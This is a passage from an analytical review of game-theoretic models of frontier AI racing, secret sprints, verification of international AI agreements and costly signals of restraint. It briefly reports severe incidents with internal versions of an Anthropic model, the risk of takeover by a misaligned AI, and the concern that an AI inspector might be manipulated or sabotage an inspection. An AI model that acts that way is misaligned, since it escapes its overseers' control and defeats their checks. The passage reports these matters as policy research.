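In the middle region, both firms would rather pace together than race together, and both know it, but they may still race. The table shows why for a constant hazard of 0.8, assuming each firm picks one speed at the start and keeps it forever.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Firm races | 0.43 | 0.36 |

These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing becomes possible when firms can see and respond to each other's moves. If a pacing rival responds to a sprint by racing immediately, the sprinter gets 0.36 instead of 0.43, which is less than the 0.40 it had before sprinting. This makes the game an assurance game, in which a firm's best choice depends on whether it expects its rival to keep pacing.

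Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that has a small lead and is on the threshold, at an effective hazard of 0.9. Per unit of its current profit, racing immediately is worth 0.345. Pacing until its rival draws level is worth 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by their formula, 0.370 if the rival paces from then on. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace once level. It can't work out from the payoffs whether that chance is 5% or 95%.

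Pacing can also survive with other kinds of profit. If the hazard never exceeds a certain ceiling, two firms with quite different profits can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever if either firm stops pacing. This threat works if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point.

However, cooperation between the firms is not necessarily safe. When *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing and waiting. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

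### The gain from a secret sprint

In the paper's last model, each firm keeps a new AI system internal for a fixed time *L* before deploying it, and its rival sees the system only then. Profits and danger both depend on what the firms have deployed. Suppose two firms have been pacing, and one secretly begins to race at time 0. Its rival sees nothing unusual until time *L*, when the racing firm deploys the first system it developed at the faster pace. The rival then races too, but the first firm already has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Because both now develop at top speed, the rival never closes the gap.

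The lead multiplies the sprinter's later profits by exp[*β*(1 − *g*)*L*], compared with a sprint the rival had spotted immediately. If no one ever spotted it, the sprint would be worth

*N* = 1/(*r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*),

which differs from *R* only in that the rival keeps moving at speed *g*. With a lag of *L*, the value of the sprint lies between the two:

*B*(*L*) = *N* − (*N* − *R*) exp[−(*r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*)*L*].

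It equals *R* when *L* is zero and approaches *N* as *L* grows. Pacing survives as long as *B*(*L*) is no greater than *P*. Setting the two equal gives the longest lag at which it does:

*L*\* = ln[(*N* − *R*)/(*N* − *P*)] / (*r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*).

Fudenberg and Koh give no numerical values for *L*\*. The values below come from an independent calculation using their formula, for a constant hazard with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. Pacing is worth 0.400 in every row.

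| Hazard *λ* | Sprint spotted at once | Sprint never spotted | Longest lag *L*\* | Lasting profit gain from the lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.408 | 0.87 | 55% |

If the hazard is below 0.5, sprinting has a higher payoff than pacing even when the rival detects it immediately, so pacing fails however short the detection lag is. At a hazard of 1 or more, sprinting has no higher payoff than pacing even if it is never detected, so pacing can be sustained whatever the lag.

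When the danger is greater, pacing can survive longer secrecy, because a firm that sprints risks its own profits. Pacing firms are never exposed to the hazard, so the value of pacing does not depend on it, but a sprinter keeps its lead only until disaster strikes. At a hazard of 0.6, a permanent profit gain of a little over 4% is enough to tempt a firm to sprint. At 0.95, the gain would have to exceed 55%, and building a lead that large in secret takes longer. This reasoning requires the firm to know the danger. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.6 when it is really 0.8 will sprint at a lag that a better-informed firm would have tolerated.

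The limit on the lag also rises steeply with the speed of safety research, *g*, because a sprinter gains less ground on a rival that is pacing faster. At a hazard of 0.6, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the limit from 0.09 to 0.28.

In this model a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, because a pacing firm has nothing to wait for and faster news only shortens the head start that a cheating firm can build. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster news could undermine a plan to stop together, because firms lost less by waiting for proof.

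### Possible is not the same as likely

*L*\* is the lag at which pacing stops being an equilibrium, even for a firm that is certain its rival will pace. A firm with doubts about its rival needs a shorter lag for pacing to be worthwhile. Suppose the rival will either pace until it sees a sprint or race regardless, and the firm must choose between the same two plans. If the firm paces and the rival races, the firm finds out only after the lag *L* and never catches up.

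With a hazard of 0.8, the same payoff formulas imply that the firm must be 32% sure that its rival will pace before pacing is worthwhile at a lag of 0.05, 52% sure at 0.1, 78% at 0.2 and 94% at 0.3. Pacing therefore becomes the riskier bet at less than a third of the lag at which it becomes impossible. Secrecy increases both the gain from sprinting and the loss from misplaced trust, but the formula for *L*\* reflects only the gain.

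Extreme danger does not guarantee pacing either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when progress is hidden, joint racing is an equilibrium outcome at every lag and every hazard level. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot make the world safer by slowing down, since the rival sets the frontier, so it may as well keep up. When there is no lag, they rule out universal racing at high hazards, but they use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which a firm's plan must also be sensible in situations that the plan would never bring about. Under that requirement, a firm with a small lead would slow down. For hidden progress they use the weaker concept, which strengthens their result that no equilibrium sustains pacing at low hazards but weakens their result that joint racing is an equilibrium outcome at any hazard.

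### How far internal models run ahead of public ones

The lag in the model also exists in practice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. The practice is not new. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. The survey also found that many developers do not disclose how long outsiders had access, so the known cases may not be typical.

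The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had it for at least six weeks before the company announced it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, dates the first internal use to 24 February and notes that the public still could not use the model four months later.

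Rivals learned of the model's abilities when Anthropic announced it, so for them the lag was closer to six weeks, plus any development time before the first internal use. The longer figure is the delay before the model reached the general public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the announcement and the public release happen at the same time.

Whether lags of this length are too long depends on how much time a unit in the model represents. If a unit is one year, the limits in the table are about one month, four months and ten months, and a four-month lag would be too long at a hazard of 0.6 and barely tolerable at 0.8. But a discount rate of 3 then means that firms value a dollar of next year's profit at five cents. If a unit is ten years, the firms are far more patient and even the strictest limit is about ten months, but two racing firms would increase their profits by only about 10% a year.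 Because *r* must exceed *α* − *β*, the model has either very impatient firms or slow growth, so one cannot tell from it whether today's lags are short enough.

The gap between public and internal models also depends on the pace of progress, since a month's delay leaves a larger gap when progress is faster. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported concerns from more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models at both companies are far more capable than the public ones. These claims are testimony rather than measurements, and some of the sources want the companies to change course. They do show that news of internal models can leak before release, which makes the effective lag shorter than the official one.

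Independent measurements are scarce. METR, an evaluation organisation, said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it planned to assess the risk at each company as a whole, using tests of its most advanced models, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Fudenberg and Koh suggest going further by placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside a company to track its internal research. Accepting an evaluator removes a firm's own temptation to sprint, because its rival would find out quickly, but it doesn't remove the rival's temptation.

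Companies can also shorten the lag by publishing figures on their own progress, but only if rivals believe the figures. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reports that OpenAI published figures on its pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in November 2026, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

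The law is beginning to cover internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues describe rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to report on the risks of internal models. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that frontier AI rules differ widely, and that some apply only to external release or exempt research and development in vague terms. Even a strict reporting rule might not provide the information the game-theoretic model requires, because confidential reports on what a company has built go to the regulator, not to a rival deciding whether to keep pacing.

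### What changes if the assumptions fail

The model has two firms, but the frontier AI industry has more, and a pacing arrangement would have to hold for all of them. If a firm needed to be 52% sure that four rivals would all pace, and judged each independently, it would have to be about 85% sure of each. Having more firms may also increase the emphasis on speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom once someone succeeds.

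In the model, both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is. In practice nobody does, and two careful firms could disagree about where it is. The more optimistic firm would believe it was pacing while its rival believed it was sprinting. Under the strategy that sustains pacing in the middle region, any departure from pacing starts a permanent race.

The firms might also discover that they passed the threshold some time ago. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, two level firms that expect to pace afterwards will pause for safety to catch up only if the wait is no longer than about 0.1 units of time. Otherwise, they do better to race on. A higher hazard makes them willing to wait longer only up to a point, and never longer than about 0.34, because they remain exposed while they wait and are unlikely to survive a long pause. Pacing is therefore much easier to start before the frontier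 crosses the threshold than after.

In the game-theoretic model, the lag before release is the same for every AI model and outside the firms' control. Real firms choose when to release their models, though governments sometimes decide for them. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites American restrictions on the release of two models and Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can lead firms to deploy too early so they can gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long so they can learn from a rival's experience.

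A firm that can choose its release lag can also hide a sprint for longer by withholding the model that would reveal it. The lost sales limit the temptation to do this, unless the hidden model is useful inside the firm. A model that speeds up research, for example, could increase the firm's lead without earning anything from customers. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use, but for other reasons. It argues that a wide gap between internal and public models raises the risk of a takeover by a misaligned AI or by a small group controlling an AI. It counts the effect on the race as a drawback of public release, because rivals can use a released model in their research and narrow the leader's lead.

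Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) would also require the company to release the model to the public during that time. Amodei's version would slow the growth of a hidden lead, and Patel's would also let rivals see the model before it could contribute to its successor. Under Patel's version, however, a company could not use a model for that work at all if it was too dangerous to release.

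Fudenberg and Koh's lag result depends most heavily on the assumption that an internal model is harmless until the firm deploys it. Evidence from 2026 contradicts this. Nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview involved earlier, internal versions, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review. Business Today reports that the company has since said that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

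If internal models are dangerous from the start, a firm has less reason to sprint in secret, because it faces the danger immediately but has to wait until *L* for the extra profit. With the numbers used above and any constant hazard over 0.5, the sprint is never worthwhile, however long the lag. Secrecy would then no longer threaten pacing between two firms that understood the danger, provided their internal models brought them no benefit before release. A firm that wrongly believed its unreleased models were harmless would still sprint whenever the lag exceeded *L*\*.

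## Verification that each side must choose to allow

A government has some choice over how long a rival stays uninformed about its AI progress. It can keep records of its own AI industry and let the rival's inspectors check them, or it can refuse. Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress does not include this choice. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model it in *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 RAND report, for two states that are competing to reach AGI and cannot directly see whether the other is holding back.

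The model has two stages. First, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what domestic policy requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply with mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. Cheating is a hidden action, like the secret sprint in the previous section, but here the states' earlier choices affect how easy it is to hide.

RAND's summary of the report lists four findings but omits the equations and parameter values behind them. The first is that a state cannot prove it is complying if its AI industry is opaque even to its own government. Registries of computing power, licences, audits of facilities and incident reports create evidence that a government could show to a rival. The confidential reports that developers already owe to regulators can also serve this purpose. These records are not enough, though, because a government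 that knows everything about its industry can still choose to show a rival only some of it.

### Less time left to punish cheating

The second and third findings concern what stops a state from cheating. A state that expects to suffer from the catastrophe it might cause has some reason not to cheat, even if nobody is watching. Fear of catastrophe does not deter a state that cheats only to reach AGI first, so its rival must be able to detect and punish the cheating. But as AGI comes to seem near, the rival has less time left to punish it.

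A simple example, which is not RAND's model, shows how quickly detection can lose its deterrent effect. Suppose each period of mutual restraint is worth 1 to a state, and cheating in secret brings a one-time gain of 5. If the rival detects the cheating, restraint ends from the next period on. AGI arrives with probability *h* in each period, and its arrival ends the game. The states do not discount the future.

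A state can then expect (1 − *h*)/*h* more periods of restraint after the current one. If the rival detects cheating with probability *q*, a state that cheats loses *q*(1 − *h*)/*h* on average. Restraint holds if this is at least 5, or

*q* ≥ 5*h*/(1 − *h*).

The table gives the detection chance needed in this case and in two variations. In the first, a state that cheats also loses 3 on average from the added risk of catastrophe, so its net gain is only 2. In the second, a state caught cheating loses 7 once AGI arrives, for instance because it forfeits a promised share of the benefits.

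| Chance of AGI each period | Further periods expected | Detection chance needed | With a shared risk of catastrophe | With a penalty after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 26% | 11% | 19% |
| 10% | 9 | 56% | 22% | 31% |
| 25% | 3 | None is high enough | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | None is high enough | None is high enough | 63% |

Without the variations, even certain detection fails to deter cheating once *h* exceeds one in six, because the states then expect fewer than five more periods of restraint and would gain more by cheating than they would lose by giving up those periods. Shared risk helps, but it also fails when AGI is close enough. The penalty after AGI still deters cheating because it does not depend on how much time is left.

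RAND therefore recommends that states develop ways to tie what each gets after AGI to how it behaved before, while ordinary punishment can still back them up. A threat to give a cheater less after AGI is hard to make credible, because a state that cheats successfully may reach AGI first, and its rival might then be unable to carry out the threat.

Each state acts on its own estimate of *h*, whatever the true value is. If one state puts *h* at 5% and the other at 25%, the second will cheat however good the monitoring is, unless something besides the loss of future restraint deters it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about exaggerated claims of rapid progress therefore applies to agreements as well as races.

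In the opinion piece *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough to deter it. The example supports this view while AGI seems distant, because a 26% chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating, but it supports it less once states think AGI is near.

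### Less time left to respond

Gan's working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives another reason why monitoring might become less effective. Two countries agree to pause their capability research when one is about six months ahead. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme would advance faster the later it began. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it began cheating at the start, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. After two years, the leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond as it had at the start, even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

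Gan combines this shrinking window with a game in which monitoring costs money. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the rival never responds, and 1.0 if both race. Monitoring of intensity *m* uncovers cheating at a rate of *m* findings a month, so it catches a country within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − exp(−*mw*). A country that the monitors catch ends up in the race. Complying is therefore the better choice if

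*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring and gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept monitoring only if *m* is at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's window falls below this minimum 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, cooperation could not begin.

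With a window of 12 months, the monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive on average has only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. A government might not accept a 68% chance that an attempt would succeed. Lowering that to 10% would take an *m* of 0.19, more than three times the level the countries would agree to.

The 12-month catch-up time comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so Gan's dates are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the underlying simulation the overtaken leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, after the pause ends. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage.

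The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. The effect is worse for countries that are closely matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline monitoring cost, no agreement between the two could begin.

In Gan's model, fear of catastrophe can discourage punishment as well as cheating, an effect not among RAND's findings, because the victim punishes by restarting a dangerous race. With the payoffs above, the victim still does better by restarting, since it gets 1.0 from the race and 0.6 from waiting. Gan also tries the much higher risks of the AI Futures scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. The threat becomes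 believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### When each side waits for the other

RAND's fourth finding is that states may never build the means of verification, even if both would prefer restraint. Oversight burdens a state and, in this setting, benefits it only if its rival becomes verifiable too.

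Suppose, again as an illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of two states, and that making its industry verifiable lowers the first state's payoff by 2 and the second's by 8. The first state should open up if it sees at least a 20% chance that the second will too, while the second needs to see at least an 80% chance that the first will. If each expects the other to stay opaque, both will, even though both would be better off opening up together.

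This has the same structure as the assurance game described at the start, except that each state chooses whether to open up to verification instead of whether to play safe. The state that loses more from transparency is harder to persuade, and RAND concludes that this state determines whether restraint is feasible. RAND therefore suggests that a state consider helping its rival build oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms.

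### Inspections that reveal too much

The main drawback of transparency may be the security risk rather than the expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose secrets and so weaken the inspected side. They developed the argument for weapons and do not discuss AI agreements.

In one model, the first of two states might secretly arm, and the second can make peaceful offers or turn to conflict, either by going to war or by starting an arms race. The first state chooses whether to admit inspectors. If it doesn't, the second must rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. If it does, the second is more likely to notice an attempt to arm, but may also do better in a conflict because it has learned where the first is weak.

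A deal has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that detection must be likely enough to deter cheating. In slightly simplified notation, this means

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and *G* is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded than if the other state punished it. The left-hand side is what it stands to lose. *S* is the most the other state can offer as a reward for complying. Everyone can see a successful attempt, and the other state detects a failed one with probability *τ*. In either case, it withdraws the reward. The discount factor *δ* converts a payoff one period later into its present value.

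The *security requirement* is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some imperfect level of inspection would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

The table applies Coe and Vaynman's conditions to invented numbers. The issues in dispute are worth 20 in total over time. A conflict today would give the inspecting state 10 and the other state 8, and would destroy the remaining 2. Arming would raise the other state's payoff from conflict to 16. An attempt to arm would reduce its payoff by 0.1 and have a 10% chance of success. The discount factor is 0.95, and the chance of detection without inspections is 10%. If what the inspecting state has learned raises its payoff from conflict, the other state's payoff falls by the same amount.

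| Inspecting state's gain in a conflict for each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.25 | 30% | 62% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 34% | 36% | Barely |
| 1 | 49% | 23% | No |

The more inspections reveal, the less inspection the inspected state can safely allow. The level of detection needed to deter cheating also rises, because a stronger inspecting state demands more and leaves less to reward compliance. In the last row, every inspection regime either detects too little for one side or reveals too much for the other. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

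Gan's game leaves this problem out, since its monitoring cost covers only resources. Adding the fear of exposure to that cost gives a rough idea of how much the fear matters. If it raised the cost of each unit of monitoring by about three-quarters, the countries in Gan's example could not cooperate even at the start of the pause.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's main evidence comes from three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The first is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it feared the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so they did not take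 the lack of direct evidence as a sign that the programmes had ended. The United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but made no comparable deals on armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that broader limits would have required because it feared inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. The two sides accepted inspections only rarely, when they thought the risk to their secrets was small, as in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

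It is hard to tell from such cases how much the fear of exposure mattered, because a government that wants to cheat can give the same reason for refusing inspectors. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had more than one motive for resisting inspections. Coe and Vaynman partly answer this objection with records of what policymakers believed, and excuses less easily explain the pattern across types of weapon.

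Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, easy to mistake for civilian work and close to other secrets. A frontier data centre is large and hard to hide, more like a warship than a cyberweapon. But the same chips can train a prohibited model or serve ordinary customers, so an inspector has to find out what they are being used for. The building may also hold a company's most valuable models, unpublished methods and customer data. For a state that fears losing a technological lead, an inspector who could copy any of these might be more dangerous than a rival that cheats.

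### Checking a training run without seeing it

Recent technical work tries to allow detection without exposure. This would move two states from the bottom row of the last table towards the top, which is why RAND recommends investing in the work.

The most discussed tool is the *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how two parties who distrust each other could use one to audit an AI model. The processor issues a signed report that identifies the software running inside the enclave. Each party releases its secret data to the enclave only after checking that the signature is valid, the report is fresh and the software matches the version it agreed to. Neither has to rely on the other's word or on a central authority.

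Two states could apply the same idea to a treaty by agreeing on a program that reads the records of a training run and reports only whether the run followed the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a similar scheme in which special chips would confirm that a run met agreed limits on computing power, data and model size, or that the model scored well enough on safety tests, without revealing the figures. If such chips were scarce, states could use them only to test the finished model.

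The technology for such verification was not ready in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that secure enclaves on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, whereas a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would take one to four years before an enclave could prove that a developer had trained, tested and released the same model. It was unclear whether existing chips could be made secure enough or whether states would need new ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers enclaves promising, but as one part of a six-layer verification scheme.

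Trusting an enclave's report also requires trusting the manufacturer, whose signature authenticates it. A company auditing another company's model may accept this, but a government may not if the manufacturer is based in the rival's country or if the rival can spend years attacking the chip in its own laboratories. A flaw could be worse than having no enclave, because a state could exploit it to cheat while the other side received false proof of compliance.

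*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that is meant to avoid this dependence by recording the network traffic of a group of AI chips in a way that both sides can trust. A separate check is needed to establish whether the work that a state declares is allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses measurements of the electric current that a chip draws. These do not require access to the model, but measurements detailed enough to identify the work might also leak information about the model.

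*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates checks on what chips are doing, which can catch prohibited work as it runs, from audits of declared training runs, which catch false declarations afterwards. It bases both on gathering chips into monitored facilities, so neither can catch a state that has kept some of its chips elsewhere. Someone still has to look for hidden data centres, which may require the intrusive searches that states are most likely to refuse.

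### Research that needs few chips

An agreement to halt progress may also have to cover research into better algorithms, which is harder to verify than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

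Some cheating would still be visible. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips to test its ideas. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, so it is feasible to watch them. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and a copied AI system is much harder to find than a person.

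Scher lists 28 ways to check on research. Several of these methods would expose a great deal, among them searches of homes and computers, interviews with scientists, and software that monitors employees' devices. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections of any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no country has used this power.

Scher suggests limiting the exposure by having an AI system read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read all the relevant code, and that it was competent, resistant to manipulation by the laboratory and not itself trying to sabotage the inspection. Until they can establish this, rivals will probably find limits on large training runs easier to verify than a ban on research.

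## Costly signals of restraint

Even thorough inspections cannot show why a developer behaves as it does, and cheap talk reveals little about its motives. An action reveals more if a careless developer would lose too much by taking it. Economists and political scientists call such an action a *costly signal*.

### How an action can reveal a type

Suppose a developer is either careful or reckless, and its rival will slow down only if it believes the developer is careful. The slowdown is worth 3 to a careful developer, which can then take its time too, and 5 to a reckless one, which would use it to pull ahead.

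In this model, an expensive gesture that costs both types the same, such as giving away a large sum of money, cannot show that a developer is careful. Being believed is worth 3 to a careful developer and 5 to a reckless one, so the gesture would have to cost at most 3 for the careful developer to make it and at least 5 for the reckless one to refuse. At a cost of 4, the reckless developer would come out 1 ahead if the rival believed it, while the careful one would end up 1 behind. The rival can work this out and would distrust anyone who made the gesture, so nobody makes it. At a cost of 2, the gesture would be worthwhile for both types and would not tell them apart.

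Admitting an outside inspector can succeed where the gesture fails. The inspection itself lowers the careful developer's payoff by 1, through staff time and disruption, and would lower the reckless developer's by 6, because the inspector would discover the tests it had skipped. With the benefit of the rival's trust included, the careful developer ends up 2 better off, while the reckless one would end up 1 worse off. Only careful developers admit inspectors, so the rival can trust those that do.

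This is a separating equilibrium, since the rival learns a developer's type from what it does. In a pooling equilibrium it would learn nothing. If trust is worth *v* to the careful type and *v*′ to the reckless type, and the signal costs them *k* and *k*′, the types can separate when

*k* ≤ *v* and *k*′ ≥ *v*′.

A signal can therefore work even if the careful developer loses little by sending it, as long as the reckless one would lose a lot. The careful developer loses a quarter as much by accepting the inspector as it would have lost by making the useless gesture.

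Once careful developers admit inspectors, a developer that refuses looks reckless. But if an inspection put a careful developer's trade secrets at risk, reducing its payoff by 4 instead of 1, that developer would also refuse, and its rival would mistake it for a reckless one. The security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe can therefore undermine signals of restraint as well as treaties.

Separation may not happen even when it is possible. If the rival already thinks most developers are careful, it may slow down without proof. Neither type then needs to pay for an inspector, and a reckless developer benefits from the others' good reputation.

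### A first step of the right size

A concession to the rival can separate the types in the same way. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. He developed the argument further in a 2005 book. He writes about relations between states and does not discuss AI.

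In Kydd's model, two players choose twice whether to cooperate, and the first round is a trial for the second. For AI developers, the first round might be a month's pause in training and the second a much longer one. The payoffs below come from a laboratory version of the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020).

| Outcome | Trustworthy player | Exploitative player |
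|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cuts corners while the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both cut corners | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the rival cuts corners | −1 | −1 |

The trustworthy player has the preferences of the assurance game, and the exploitative player has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *α*, the size of the first step.

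Suppose each player thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single round, both would cut corners, because a trustworthy player cooperates only if it thinks the chance that its rival is trustworthy is at least 1/2. With two rounds, a player that cooperates in the first can earn its rival's trust for the second. That trust is worth 2/3 whether or not the player is itself trustworthy, because it has a one-third chance of meeting a trustworthy rival and the payoff is then 2.

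Both types run the same risk by cooperating in the first step, but only the exploitative player gives up a chance to take advantage of its rival. If the first step is as large as the second (*α* = 1), cooperating in it lowers a trustworthy player's payoff by 1/3 on average and an exploitative player's by 1. The trust this earns is worth more than 1/3 but less than 1, so only the trustworthy player cooperates in the first step.

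| Size of first step *α* | Cost to trustworthy player | Cost to exploitative player | Who would pay it for trust worth 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.4 | Both |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | Trustworthy only |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Neither |

For any trust *t* below 1/2, the condition for separation is *α*(1 − 2*t*) ≤ 2*t* ≤ *α*, so the first step *α* must be at least 2*t* and at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Trust *t* | Smallest first step that separates | Largest first step that separates |
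|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4 |

Some first step works however low the trust. This is Kydd's answer to the *offensive realists*, international relations scholars who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. They object that a concession is either too risky for a trustworthy state or so small that a hostile one will copy it. The table shows that a workable step always exists between these extremes, but that distrustful players could easily miss it. At a trust of 5%, the largest workable step is only about 11% bigger than the smallest. Each player would also have to know how much the other trusts it, and rivals that distrustful are unlikely to agree on the figure.

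When trust is 1/2 or higher, the first step can be too small to expose exploitative developers. Both types then cooperate in the first round, and the exploitative ones cheat in the second, when more is at stake. If trust is 2/3, the first step would have to be a third larger than the main agreement to expose them. So when two developers already trust each other fairly well, cooperation on a small first step is little evidence that either will keep a harder promise.

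### Four kinds of costly signal

The gesture and the inspector differ in when the sender takes a loss and whether that loss depends on what it does later. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of signal. A government *sinks costs* when it immediately spends something it cannot recover. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to face a penalty later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish it for abandoning.

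Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these are only two of four possibilities.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Price depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

*Installment costs* fall due in the future whether or not the sender keeps its word. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. The sender pays *reducible costs* at the start but can recover them by doing what it said it would do. Quek gives the example of a state that builds bomb shelters to back up a threat of war. The shelters are expensive, but they reduce the state's losses if it fights.

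A developer promising to invest in safety could use any of the four kinds of costly signal. It could give money to an independent institute (a sunk cost), sign a long, non-cancellable contract for outside testing (installment costs), pay a deposit that it gets back if it meets its commitments (a reducible cost), or agree to a fine for breaking them (tied hands).

Real signals often mix the four types. Mobilising troops costs money at once, but it also makes a war easier to win. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk costs in the research literature and found almost no clear-cut cases, so it seems that governments seldom use the kind of signal that is purest in theory.

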